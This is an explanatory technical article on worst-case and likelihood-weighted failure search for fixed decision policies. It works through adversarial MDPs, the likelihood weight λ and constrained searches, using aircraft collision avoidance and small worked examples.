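# Worst-case and likelihood-weighted failure analysis of fixed policies

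## What is being tested, and what does the adversary control?

Failure analysis of a fixed policy studies, mostly in simulation, how a finished decision rule can go wrong. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. It might determine when an aircraft should climb, when a car should brake, or how a language model answers a prompt. Once the designers have stopped training the policy, a tester can let an adversary control everything that happens around it. The adversary is a search program that looks for events that make the policy fail. Some adversaries look only for the greatest harm. Others also penalize improbable events, which steers them toward failures that might plausibly occur. The two searches can find quite different failures in the same policy, and a tester cannot draw the same conclusions from them.

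The main texts come from one group of researchers around Mykel Kochenderfer at Stanford University. *Policy Validation* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, gives a compact treatment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) compares the search algorithms. A book-length treatment, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), had not yet appeared in early October 2026. MIT Press has announced it for about 10 November, but a talk at JuliaCon (2025) had already pointed to a free PDF. Kochenderfer is an author of all three texts, so where their definitions agree, the agreement reflects one school's convention and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

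### An encounter between two aircraft

A collision avoidance system warns pilots of nearby traffic and directs them to climb or descend. It gets the positions of other aircraft from their transponders, with limited accuracy. Nobody knows in advance how quickly and firmly the pilots will comply, or what the other aircraft will do. An early alert leaves time to manoeuvre, but a system that always alerts early orders many needless manoeuvres, as Kochenderfer and his co-authors explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook.

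A simplified version of the aircraft collision-avoidance problem, used for teaching, has a single intruder approaching head-on at a constant closing speed. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of four quantities: the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the seconds left until the two could collide. The *action* is the advisory: climb, descend, or nothing. The *transition model*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s, and it represents everything the system does not determine.

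Each step also has a *reward*. The textbook's *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* problem imposes a penalty of 1 if the intruder is within 50 metres when the time to collision reaches zero, and 0.01 for each change of advisory. The sum of the rewards is the *return*. (For processes with no end, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite.) With these penalties, a hundred changes of advisory reduce the return as much as one collision. This ratio reflects the designers' judgment about how to weigh nuisance against danger, and a tester who measures harm by lost return adopts that judgment.

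States, actions, transition model and reward together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if the next state depends only on the present state and action. Kochenderfer and his co-authors give this definition in *Exact Solution Methods*, another chapter of the book. The state includes the previous advisory to meet this condition, because otherwise the state and action would not determine whether the advisory had just changed.

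A *policy*, π, maps each state to an action. The textbook has two for this problem. The simple one issues an advisory when the aircraft are within 50 metres of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds from a potential collision. It tells the pilots to climb if they are above the intruder and to descend otherwise. The other is the optimal policy for the model, computed by dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the encounter.

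### The probability of a whole encounter

A *trajectory*, τ, is the full sequence of states and actions from the start of an encounter to its end. Its probability is

P(τ) = b(s₁) ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where b(s₁) is the probability that the encounter begins in state s₁ and the product runs over all the steps that follow. The actions contribute no factors of their own, because a deterministic policy leaves nothing to chance: given the state, the action is π(s). The tester's choice of b and T is the *nominal model*, and P(τ) is the *trajectory likelihood* under that model. Where states are continuous, as altitudes are, P(τ) is a probability density.

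Products of this kind shrink fast. A thousand steps with probability 0.1 each multiply to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log P(τ) = log b(s₁) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the same thousand steps give a manageable −2,303. Nothing is lost in the ranking, since the logarithm rises whenever the probability rises. The sum has a second advantage, which matters more for what follows: it splits into one term per step, just as the return does, and so an adversary's reward can combine lost return and log-likelihood step by step.

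An exercise in *Policy Validation* illustrates the terms. The first state follows a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 6. Each next state follows a normal distribution with mean 2s + a and standard deviation 5, where s is the current state and a is the action. A trajectory passes through the states 6.0, 1.4 and 6.0, with actions 2.2 and 0.7 in between. Its log-likelihood is about −11.18, the sum of −2.72 for the first state, −5.81 for the first transition and −2.65 for the second. The first transition is the least likely because the model's mean is 14.2 and the next state is 1.4, more than two and a half standard deviations away. An adversary penalized for improbability would incur most of its penalty at that step.

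### The policy stays as it is

People usually use an MDP to find the best policy. Here the tester already has a policy and substitutes π(s) wherever the model has an action. The system then has no decisions left to make, so the tester can treat the policy as a predictable part of the environment. The tester studies how bad the outcomes can get under this policy and leaves the question of whether a better one exists to the designers.

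Policy evaluation, the standard calculation of a policy's average return, also starts with a fixed policy. The adversarial test searches among the possible outcomes instead of averaging over them. Robust dynamic programming, by contrast, is a design method. It picks the actions that do best under the least favourable of several models, producing a new policy that would need its own test.

In practice, the *system under test* includes sensors and control software as well as the policy. Corso and colleagues hold both the system and its environment fixed and vary only the *disturbances*, which are whatever the adversary sets. A sequence of disturbances x then determines the sequence of states, s = f(x), so a tester who has saved x can replay the failure exactly. If the system makes random choices, the tester has to include its random seed in x, or the replay may come out differently. The tester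 can also treat the system as a black box, running it and watching the result without knowing its internals, which is often the only option for large neural networks.

### What the adversary may set

In the textbook's version, the adversary chooses the next state directly. If the policy commands a climb, the adversary picks the resulting altitude and vertical rate, with a penalty that depends on how improbable they are under T. This is the simplest formulation mathematically, but it combines the pilots' reaction, the weather and the intruder's behaviour into a single choice, so the failure appears as a series of positions with no indication of what caused them.

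Other tests give the adversary control over less. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the survey lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and environmental conditions such as weather. With sensor noise, for example, the aircraft might be 40 metres above the intruder while the instrument reads 60. The simple policy has a threshold of 50 metres, so it issues no advisory. The aircraft still moves according to the nominal model, and only the reading is false. To estimate how likely such a failure is, the tester needs a probability model of sensor errors, including whether an error at one second makes the same error more likely at the next. One faulty instrument that misreads for twenty seconds may be far more likely than twenty independent misreadings in a row.

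If the adversary flies the intruder instead, the tester needs a model of how pilots behave, including what they would never do. An intruder free to chase the other aircraft can probably force a collision whatever policy that aircraft follows. Corso and colleagues mention a driving test that handles the same problem by penalising disturbances that break traffic rules. Inputs can also serve as disturbances, such as a simulator's random seed or a prompt to a language model. For prompts, the nominal model would have to be a distribution over the prompts that users actually send.

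Each of these choices defines a different test. A policy that withstands every sensor error in the allowed set may still fail against some intruder manoeuvres. A tester also cannot compare the likelihoods of two failures across these tests, because one is the probability of a series of misreadings and the other is the probability of a series of manoeuvres. None of the tests covers possible errors in the nominal model itself, which the textbook treats as a separate source of uncertainty.

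### Three tasks

The tester must define failure before starting a search. The textbook defines a collision as a separation under 50 metres at the moment the aircraft pass. Corso and colleagues give a formal requirement for near mid-air collisions that the horizontal separation must never be under 500 feet while the vertical separation is under 100 feet. Two aircraft that pass with 40 metres (131 feet) of altitude between them have collided by the textbook's definition but meet Corso and colleagues' requirement. Both are safety properties, which require that some bad event never happen. It makes sense to search for examples because a single trajectory is enough to show a violation.

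With a requirement ψ and a disturbance model p(x), Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

- *Falsification* is the search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. The probability p(x) plays no part.
- *Most-likely-failure analysis* is the search for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that violate ψ.
- *Failure probability estimation* is the calculation of the total probability of every x that violates ψ.

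Suppose, for example, that exactly three trajectories end in a collision under the 50-metre definition. One passes at 45 metres and has probability 4 in 10,000, another passes at 30 metres and has probability 1 in 10,000, and the third is a direct hit with probability 1 in a million. Falsification is complete once it finds any one of them. The most likely failure is the pass at 45 metres. The failure probability is the sum of all three probabilities, 0.000501.

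Worst-case analysis searches for the greatest loss over an allowed set of disturbances, so it returns the direct hit if the tester counts a closer pass as a greater loss. Falsification is a weaker form of worst-case analysis. It also ignores how probable the disturbances are, but it stops at the first violation and need not find the gravest. If every failure has a loss above some threshold and every safe trajectory has a loss below it, solving the worst-case problem exactly also settles falsification, because the worst trajectory will be a failure unless the allowed set contains none. The other two tasks are *likelihood-weighted*. One uses probability to rank failures, and the other uses it to weight how much each failure adds to the total.

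### Why not simply simulate?

For a small problem with discrete states, policy evaluation gives the exact collision probability without simulation by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. But the time to solve the system directly grows with the cube of the number of states, and each additional aircraft or sensor multiplies that number. For larger problems, the obvious alternative is to draw encounters from the nominal model, run the policy, and count the collisions.

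Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray estimated the collision probability of their optimal policy from 10,000 simulated encounters. Three ended in collision, giving an estimate of 0.0003. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate is likely to stray, is 0.000173. Dividing it by the estimate gives a *relative standard error* of 0.578, or 58 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.00004 to 0.00064. It includes negative probabilities because the normal approximation behind it breaks down with so few collisions. Kochenderfer and colleagues point to a Bayesian alternative, which uses a beta distribution over the unknown probability. With a uniform prior, the same counts give an interval from roughly 0.0001 to 0.0009. This interval contains no negative values, but its ends still differ by a factor of eight.

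The same 10,000 runs gave a good estimate of how often the policy issues an advisory, because advisories are common. For a rare event, the relative standard error is very nearly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures in the sample. It is 0.577 for the three collisions in those runs and 0.316 for the textbook exercise, which has ten collisions in a million runs. The exercise has a hundred times as many runs, but its system is thirty times safer, so the relative error falls by less than half. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about a hundred failures, which means some 330,000 runs at the first collision rate and ten million at the second. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by drawing from a distribution with more failures and correcting for the difference.

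Random simulation is a poor way to find or count failures. If the adversary had only three options per second, a 40-second encounter would allow about 10¹⁹ disturbance sequences, and on a mature system hardly any of the probable ones end in failure. A guided search can find a failure much sooner, but its result is harder to interpret statistically when it finds none. If 10,000 independent draws from the nominal model produce no collision, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the collision probability under that model is below about 3 in 10,000. A guided search that finds no collision does not automatically provide a comparable bound, and Stanford AI Lab lists the question of how confident one can then be in the system's safety as an open problem.

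## How is the test turned into an adversarial Markov decision process?

A guided search requires a list of the adversary's possible moves at every step and a measure of how good each one is. *Policy Validation* provides both by rewriting the original decision problem as an *adversarial MDP*, in which the adversary makes the decisions and the fixed policy is part of the environment. This takes a few lines of code, and any method that solves ordinary MDPs can then run the test.

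### Swapping the decision maker

In the original problem, the policy picks the action π(s) in state s, and the next state is random. In the adversarial MDP, the adversary chooses the next state, and the transition to it is certain. The set of states stays the same, but the adversary's actions are themselves states.

The probabilities now move into the reward:

R′(s, a) = −R(s, π(s)) + λ log T(a | s, π(s))

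Here a is the next state the adversary picks. The first term turns the policy's losses into the adversary's gains, so a penalty of 1 for a collision counts as +1. The second term is zero for a transition that was certain and becomes more negative as the transition becomes less probable. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the second term counts, and the next section explains how to choose it.

The loss term does not depend on the adversary's action a, so the adversary cannot change the policy's loss at the current step, only where the system goes next. It accepts an improbable move now because of the losses that move makes possible later. A crash on the last transition therefore counts only if the solver scores the final state.

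In plain pseudocode, the conversion is a double loop:

```
ADVERSARIAL-MDP(states, T, R, π, λ)
    for each state s
        u ← π(s)                        # the fixed policy's action
        for each state n
            p ← T(n | s, u)
            if p = 0
                forbid the move from s to n
            else
                next[s, n] ← n          # follows with certainty
                reward[s, n] ← −R(s, u) + λ · log p
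    return states, next, reward, discount = 1
```

The Julia version in the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* does not check for p = 0 and keeps the original problem's discount factor. Either difference can produce wrong answers, as the last part of this section shows. The errata list that Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray maintain for the book has no correction to this algorithm. Their version also stores a transition table with one entry for every combination of state, chosen state and resulting state. With a thousand states, the table has a billion entries, all but a million of them zero, and a list of permitted moves would hold the same information.

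### Why the result is a path search

Because the adversary chooses each next state, a start state and a sequence of choices determine exactly one trajectory. The adversary's total reward is λ times the log-likelihood of the transitions, minus the policy's return. Finding the best plan is therefore a shortest-path problem on a graph with one node for each state at each time step and one directed edge for each transition with positive probability. Each edge's weight is the adversary's reward for that transition with its sign reversed.

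Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe the same reduction in model checking, the exhaustive verification of a formal model of a system. They asked what to show an engineer when the probability of reaching a bad state exceeds its permitted bound. One answer is the single most probable path to a bad state. Giving each transition a length of −log T turns multiplying probabilities into adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest one. Their models are Markov chains, which have no actions to choose, but fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. With a limit of h steps and m possible transitions, the search takes time proportional to h × m. They note that the Viterbi algorithm, a standard tool for decoding noisy signals, solves the step-limited problem equally fast.

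The step-by-step method takes far less computation than trying every path. Plain forward search visits on the order of |A|ᵈ nodes for |A| actions and a depth of d, according to *Search Algorithms* (2022), an appendix to the same textbook. In the adversarial MDP the actions are states, so a thousand states and 40 steps would mean about 10¹²⁰ nodes. The step-by-step method needs at most 40 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 40 million, comparisons. Two paths that reach the same state at the same time can continue in the same ways, so the method keeps only the better one.

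*Backward induction*, the form of dynamic programming that the example below uses, starts from the end. Write V₀(s) for the value to the adversary of finishing in state s, and Vₖ(s) for the best total it can still collect with k steps left. Then

Vₖ(s) = max over s′ of [ −R(s, π(s)) + λ log T(s′ | s, π(s)) + Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Dijkstra's algorithm, the usual first choice for finding shortest paths, requires weights that are never negative. Weights of −log T satisfy this because no probability exceeds 1, but a loss to the policy can make an arrow's weight negative. Backward induction works with weights of either sign as long as the number of steps is finite. Without a limit on steps, there may be no best path, because the adversary could repeat a loop forever if each lap gained it more in losses than it gave up in likelihood.

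### Three safety margins

A system small enough to solve by hand has safety margins of 2, 1 and 0, where 0 is a crash. Since the policy is fixed, only the resulting transition probabilities matter:

| From margin | To 2 | To 1 | To 0 (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The system starts at 2 and runs for three steps. A crash ends the run, and the policy receives a single penalty of 10 on arrival. There are no other penalties.

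Take λ = 1 and begin with one step left. From margin 2, staying put is worth log 0.90 = −0.11 to the adversary, slipping to margin 1 is worth −2.41, and crashing is worth 10 + log 0.01 = 5.39. From margin 1 a crash is worth 10 + log 0.10 = 7.70, well above the alternatives. With two steps left, each option other than a crash is worth its own log-probability plus the best value from wherever it leads:

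| Steps left | From 2, stay at 2 | From 2, slip to 1 | From 2, crash | Best value from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | −2.41 | 5.39 | 7.70 (crash) |
| 2 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.39 | 7.70 (crash) |
| 3 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.39 | 7.70 (crash) |

The adversary crashes the system on the first step. Listing the trajectories confirms that this is the most likely way to crash. Seven trajectories end in a crash, and the direct one has probability 0.01. Waiting one step and then crashing has probability 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, and going through margin 1 has probability 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009. The other four crash on the third step and are even less likely.

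For other values of λ only two trajectories can win. All crashes cost the policy the same, so the adversary prefers the likeliest one, worth 10 + λ log 0.01 = 10 − 4.605λ. Among the safe trajectories it prefers the likeliest too, which stays at margin 2 throughout, has probability 0.90³ = 0.729 and is worth −0.316λ. The two are equal when

λ = 10 / (4.605 − 0.316) ≈ 2.33

Below that value, the adversary crashes the system immediately. Above it, the adversary leaves the system alone, and the search reports no crash even though one is just as likely as before. At λ = 0, all seven crashes tie at 10, and the solver's tie-breaking rule determines which one the tester sees. It could be the least likely one, in which the system slips to 1, recovers to 2 and then crashes, with probability 0.00063.

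Backward induction also produces a decision for every state and every number of steps left. At λ = 3 the adversary does nothing from margin 2 but would still crash the system from margin 1, where the threshold with three steps left is about 5.76. The threshold also depends on the time left. At margin 2 with one step left it is 2.22, because staying safe for one step reduces the likelihood less than staying safe for three. A solver that computes a single decision per state can't represent this dependence on time. The collision avoidance problem avoids the difficulty because its state already includes the time to collision.

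### A reward for the most likely failure

If the tester only wants the most likely failure, there is no need for λ. *Policy Validation* gives a second reward with three cases:

- A run that has ended safely scores −∞ in its final state.
- A run that has ended in a failure scores 0 there.
- Every step before the end scores the log-probability of its transition, log T(a | s, π(s)).

The infinite penalty rules out every trajectory that ends safely. For a given start, each remaining trajectory's total reward equals its log-likelihood, so the most likely failure has the highest total. The original reward R no longer appears, so an adversary in the aircraft problem doesn't gain from provoking changes of advisory, as it does under the weighted reward. Only the tester's definition of failure counts, and a graze scores the same as an equally likely direct hit. In the example with three margins, the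 best total from margin 2 is −4.605, and exponentiating it gives back 0.01.

If no failure is reachable within the time limit, every path has a total reward of −∞ and the solver may return an arbitrary one, so the tester should check that the total is finite before calling the path a failure. The run should also stop at the first failure. Otherwise, the probabilities of later events reduce the trajectory's likelihood, and the same failure appears in many trajectories that differ only in what happens after it.

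Approximate solvers, which learn from sampled runs, get little guidance from an infinite penalty because every safe ending receives the same penalty. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses finite values instead. The adversary receives a non-negative bonus for a failure and, for a safe ending, a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing. This helps the search, but the adversary can now prefer a likely safe run to an unlikely failure. Suppose the miss distance in the three-margin system is the final margin and the failure bonus is zero. Staying at 2 throughout then scores −0.32 − 2 = −2.32 and the direct crash scores −4.61, so the adversary prefers the safe run. It prefers the crash only if the bonus exceeds 2.29.

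Lee and colleagues say that the gap between bonus and penalty must be sufficiently large, but the last step of their derivation makes it hard to see how large. That step replaces the sum of log-probabilities with the product of the probabilities, which is harmless when comparing two failures but not when comparing a failure with a safe ending. A product of probabilities always lies between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 would always be enough. Differences between log-likelihoods have no such limit and can grow as scenarios get longer, so a gap that worked for a ten-second test may be too small for a one-minute test.

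In one example in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) set the penalty for a safe ending at 10,000 plus a term for the distance from failure, which is probably large enough. Their formula gives an ordinary step the reward −g(a), and they recommend a g proportional to log P(a). With a positive constant, this rewards the adversary for *improbable* moves. They describe the term as promoting likely actions, so they clearly intended the opposite sign, and anyone who copies the formula should check the sign.

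The example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing also replaces the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its mean in units of its usual spread. For a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls with the square of that distance. One disturbance of 3 standard deviations followed by none has a total distance of 3 and a total squared distance of 9. Two disturbances of 2 standard deviations each have a total distance of 4 and a total squared distance of 8. If the reward uses unsquared distances, it therefore penalizes the single large disturbance less, although the two moderate ones are more likely.

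### Failures that depend on history

So far, the current state has been enough to recognise a failure, but many requirements concern the order of events, such as "never give a climb advisory straight after a descend advisory". Engineers often write these in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about time. According to *Policy Validation*, the tester can in many cases enlarge the state to include the past information needed to recognise a failure. The aircraft's state, for example, includes the previous advisory.

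Suppose two consecutive steps at margin 1 also count as a failure. The three margins can't represent this, because a system at margin 1 may have just arrived or may already have been there. Splitting margin 1 into two states, "1, just arrived" and "1, for the second step running", fixes this. The second is a failure state, which the system enters from the first with probability 0.20. The usual search then runs unchanged on four states instead of three. Slipping to 1 and staying there has probability 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018, so it replaces the direct crash as the most likely failure.

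The policy must not receive the added information. It must still choose its action from the original margin, or the tester would be testing a different policy. If the policy has memory, that memory has to be part of the state, because two runs with the same surroundings may continue differently. Lee and colleagues therefore define the simulator's state as the internal state of the system under test together with that of its environment. Each addition multiplies the number of states. A rule with five stages of memory turns a thousand states into as many as five thousand, and the number of possible transitions can grow in proportion or faster.

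### Details that change the answer

The discount factor is probably the easiest setting to get wrong, because the textbook's code copies it from the original problem. The log-likelihood of a trajectory is a plain sum, and a discount below 1 shrinks its later terms. With the three margins, a discount of 0.9 and the reward for the most likely failure, the direct crash still scores −4.61. Waiting twice and then crashing scores −0.11 − 0.09 − 3.73 = −3.93, because the discount removes 19 per cent of the crash penalty. The solver therefore returns the delayed crash as the most likely failure, although its probability is 0.0081 and the direct crash's is 0.01. Exponentiating the score gives 0.0196, which isn't the probability of either. Lee and colleagues set the discount to 1 for this reason. A tester who needs discounted returns can include the step number in the state and discount only the loss.

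The pseudocode above explicitly forbids impossible transitions, so that even at λ = 0 the adversary can use only transitions that the nominal model allows. For any positive λ, the logarithm of zero is −∞, so the adversary would never pick an impossible transition anyway. But when λ = 0, the product of zero and −∞ is undefined, and standard floating-point arithmetic returns "not a number", which can spread through the rest of the calculation. Treating the product as zero is worse, since the adversary could then jump from any state straight to a crash without penalty. Adding a tiny constant inside the logarithm, a common remedy, is also unsafe. With a constant of 10⁻¹² and λ = 0.1, the penalty for an impossible transition is only 2.76, while a crash is worth 10.

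Neither reward includes b(s₁), the probability of the start state, although the likelihood of a whole trajectory does. This makes no difference when there is a single fixed start. If the adversary can also choose the start, the tester has to add λ log b(s₁) to the weighted reward, or log b(s₁) when searching for the most likely failure. One way to do this is to add an artificial first step that leads to each possible start. Suppose 95 per cent of runs begin at margin 2 and 5 per cent at margin 1. Without the extra term, the adversary starts at 1, where the chance of an immediate crash is 0.10 instead of 0.01. With the term, starting at 1 and crashing immediately has probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, while doing so from 2 has probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so the most likely crash starts at 2.

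When states are continuous, probability densities depend on the units of measurement. Switching altitude from metres to feet divides its density by 3.28, which lowers the log-likelihood by 1.19 at every step. If all trajectories have the same number of steps, their ranking stays the same. If failures end some runs early, the log-likelihoods of longer trajectories fall more, so the choice of unit can change which failure is "most likely".

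The likelihood also depends on whether the adversary picks next states, as in the textbook, or disturbances, as in the version by Lee and colleagues. If three different pilot errors, each with probability 0.004, all lead to the same crash, the next-state version adds them and gives that transition a probability of 0.012. The disturbance version scores one error at a time and gives 0.004. The next-state version is better for judging how likely the crash is, while the disturbance version identifies a cause.

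The construction assumes that π(s) is a single action, so the tester must decide how to handle a policy that chooses actions at random. Suppose that at margin 2 the policy orders a climb with probability 0.9 and does nothing with probability 0.1, and that the crash probability is 0.001 after a climb order and 0.091 after doing nothing. The tester can treat the policy's randomness as part of the environment and average over it, which gives the crash transition a probability of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. If the adversary instead picks both the action and the outcome, and both probabilities count toward the path's likelihood, the likeliest crash is "do nothing, then crash", at 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.0091. If the action's probability is left out, that crash has a likelihood of 0.091. The tester can also leave the action to chance and let the adversary respond to it, but the solution is then a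 plan with a branch for each action, so searching for a single path is no longer enough.

A test can accidentally let the adversary control choices that the likelihood does not account for. In one version of Lee and colleagues' method, the adversary chooses the seed that fixes all of the simulator's random numbers, but the likelihood it receives covers only the disturbances. This causes no problem in their setting, because they assume that the system under test makes no random choices. But if a randomised policy drew its numbers from the same generator, the adversary would control the policy's choices without lowering the likelihood.

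## What does the weight on likelihood do?

The weighted adversary maximises the policy's loss plus λ times the trajectory's log-likelihood, so λ is the most loss the adversary will give up to raise the log-likelihood by one unit. In *Policy Validation*, Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray describe λ only as a parameter that controls the importance of likelihood, so the tester has to work out what a particular value means.

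A tenfold drop in a trajectory's probability lowers its natural log-likelihood by 2.30. With a weight of λ = 5 on log-likelihood, the adversary therefore prefers a trajectory that is a tenth as likely only if its loss is more than 11.5 higher.

### A price in units of reward

In the textbook's aircraft problem with λ = 0.1, the penalty of 1 for a collision offsets a drop of 10 in log-likelihood, which makes a trajectory about 22,000 times less likely. The penalty of 0.01 for a single change of advisory offsets a drop of 0.1, which makes a trajectory about 10 per cent less likely.

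Suppose the designers multiply every reward by 100. The ranking of policies stays the same. But at λ = 0.1, a collision now makes up for a drop of 1,000 in log-likelihood, so the adversary will accept almost any event the model allows. To restore the adversary's original behavior, the designers would have to raise λ to 10. A reported value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without the scale of the rewards.

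The effect of λ also depends on the simulator's time step. If the simulator draws an independent sensor error at every step, a misreading that lasts ten seconds requires ten improbable draws at one step per second and a hundred at ten steps per second. The higher rate makes the log-likelihood penalty for the same fault roughly ten times as large, so an unchanged λ steers the adversary away from lasting faults much more strongly.

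### The two extremes

When the number of trajectories is finite, a small enough positive λ makes the adversary pick the possible trajectory with the greatest loss, and likelihood only breaks ties. This may not hold for continuous disturbances. Suppose a normally distributed disturbance of x standard deviations causes a loss of cx. Leaving out constants, the adversary's score is cx − λx²/2, which is greatest at x = c/λ. Halving λ doubles the disturbance, and at λ = 0 there is no greatest loss unless the tester limits the disturbance's size.

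For very large λ, the adversary picks the most likely trajectory, whatever its loss. That trajectory usually contains no failure. For example, if the disturbances are independent and normal with fixed spread, the most likely trajectory is the one in which every disturbance takes its mean value. A policy that failed under those conditions would probably not have reached this kind of test.

### Four trajectories

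Between the extremes, the adversary can skip some failures altogether. Suppose a policy has only four possible trajectories, and any loss above zero counts as a failure:

| Loss | Probability | Log-likelihood | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 6 | Score at λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.989989 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.06 | **−0.07** |
| 30 | 10⁻² | −4.61 | 6.97 | **2.37** | −2.24 |
| 40 | 10⁻⁵ | −11.51 | −17.56 | −29.08 | −40.59 |
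| 80 | 10⁻⁶ | −13.82 | **10.92** | −2.89 | −16.71 |

As λ increases, the adversary switches from loss 80 to loss 30 at λ = 50/9.21 ≈ 5.43, where the difference of 50 in loss equals λ times the difference of 9.21 in log-likelihood. It stops choosing failures at λ = 30/4.595 ≈ 6.53.

The trajectory with loss 30 accounts for 99.9 per cent of the failure probability, yet the search returns it only when λ is in the narrow band between those two values. A tester who tried λ = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would find loss 80 twice, then loss 0 twice, and miss the common failure. Calculating the next λ from the trajectories already found is safer. The two extremes differ by 80 in loss and 13.81 in log-likelihood, so the next value to try is 80/13.81 ≈ 5.79, where the trajectory with loss 30 scores better than both. Repeating this for each neighbouring pair until no new trajectory appears takes five searches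 in this example, including the two for the extremes.

No value of λ selects the trajectory with loss 40, because it beats the one with loss 30 only when λ is below 1.45 and the one with loss 80 only when λ is above 17.37. Yet it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other trajectory is at least as harmful and at least as likely. (*Policy Validation* uses Pareto optimality to compare policies on safety and nuisance alerts; here we compare trajectories of one fixed policy.) If the failures with losses 30 and 80 both come from slow pilots and the one with loss 40 comes from a faulty sensor, a tester who relies on λ will never find the sensor failure.

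### Why a weighted sum skips some failures

If the four trajectories are plotted with log-likelihood on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, points with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope −λ. Maximising the score means sliding this line up and to the right until it is about to leave the last point. The line can stop only at points on the edge of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. Between the trajectories with losses 30 and 80, this edge is a straight line that passes through a loss of 67.5 at the third failure's log-likelihood. The third failure has a loss of only 40, and would need a loss above 67.5 for any λ to select it.

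This problem is old in operations research. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* (Nemhauser and Ullmann, 1968) showed that for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, the weighting method can produce an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the corresponding convex set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three mines. One yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and the third yields both in smaller amounts. The third mine can be the best compromise and still lie inside the convex hull.

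Adding more weights doesn't help. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) illustrates this with a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In the version used, the front curves inward. A learner with 11 different linear weightings failed to recover the inward part, while Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of sets of undominated outcomes, missed only one solution. The experiment tested learning algorithms in one small environment, so the numbers won't carry over to failure search, but the geometric cause is the same.

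### A floor on likelihood

A tester can avoid λ by asking for the greatest loss among trajectories that are likely enough:

maximise L(τ) subject to log P(τ) ≥ ℓ

Here L(τ) is the loss and ℓ is the lowest log-likelihood the tester will consider. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to attach a *Lagrange multiplier* λ to it and maximise L(τ) + λ(log P(τ) − ℓ). Since ℓ is constant, the weighted adversary picks the same trajectory that maximises this expression for a given λ. The likelihood weight is therefore the multiplier of the constrained problem.

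Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that multipliers can be used on arbitrary functions over any set, even if the functions aren't smooth. Any solution they find is a true solution, though they may fail to find one. If a trajectory has the highest weighted score, no trajectory that is at least as likely can be more harmful, because its score would then be higher. So the adversary's choice at λ = 6 is the worst of all trajectories with a probability of at least 0.01. If an approximate solver finds a trajectory whose score is within 2 of the maximum, no trajectory that is at least as likely is worse by more than 2.

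The two versions give different answers when the floor falls between corners of the hull. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the constrained adversary picks the trajectory with loss 40. The weighted adversary can return only the trajectory with loss 30, which isn't the worst above the floor, or the one with loss 80, whose likelihood is below the floor. The weighted version still gives an upper limit, because the expression with the multiplier has a maximum of 67.5 at λ ≈ 5.43, and the constrained answer can't exceed that. *Good and Bad Optimization Models* (2021) uses the same kind of bound for routes with a fuel limit, to judge how far a candidate might be from the best. A tester who has found only the failure with loss 30 would know that the worst loss above the floor is between 30 and 67.5.

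An adversary that can randomise closes this gap, but only on average. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be stochastic. An adversary that chose a trajectory with loss 80 three quarters of the time and one with loss 30 otherwise would have an average log-likelihood of −11.51, exactly at the floor, and an average loss of 67.5. But three quarters of its trajectories would fall below the floor, so the average is of little use to a tester who wants a single trajectory to replay.

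### Recovering the missing failures

The direct remedy is to solve the constrained problem for a series of floors. Floors of 0.5, 10⁻², 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ give losses of 0, 30, 40 and 80, respectively. The floors also keep their meaning if the designers rescale the rewards.

The search becomes harder, because the adversary has to know how much of its likelihood budget is left. *Detecting Highly Oscillatory Signals by Chirplet Path Pursuit*, a signal-processing paper with the same problem, notes that finding a shortest path under such a constraint is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem is manageable when the budget comes in whole units, so a tester can round each step's negative log-probability up to a multiple of 0.01 and add the remaining budget to the state. A total budget of 14 then has 1,400 levels, and the thousand-state, 40-step problem from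 the previous section grows from 40 million comparisons to about 56 billion. Rounding up never admits a trajectory below the floor, but it can add up to 0.4 over 40 steps, so the search may miss trajectories that are less than 1.5 times as likely as the floor requires.

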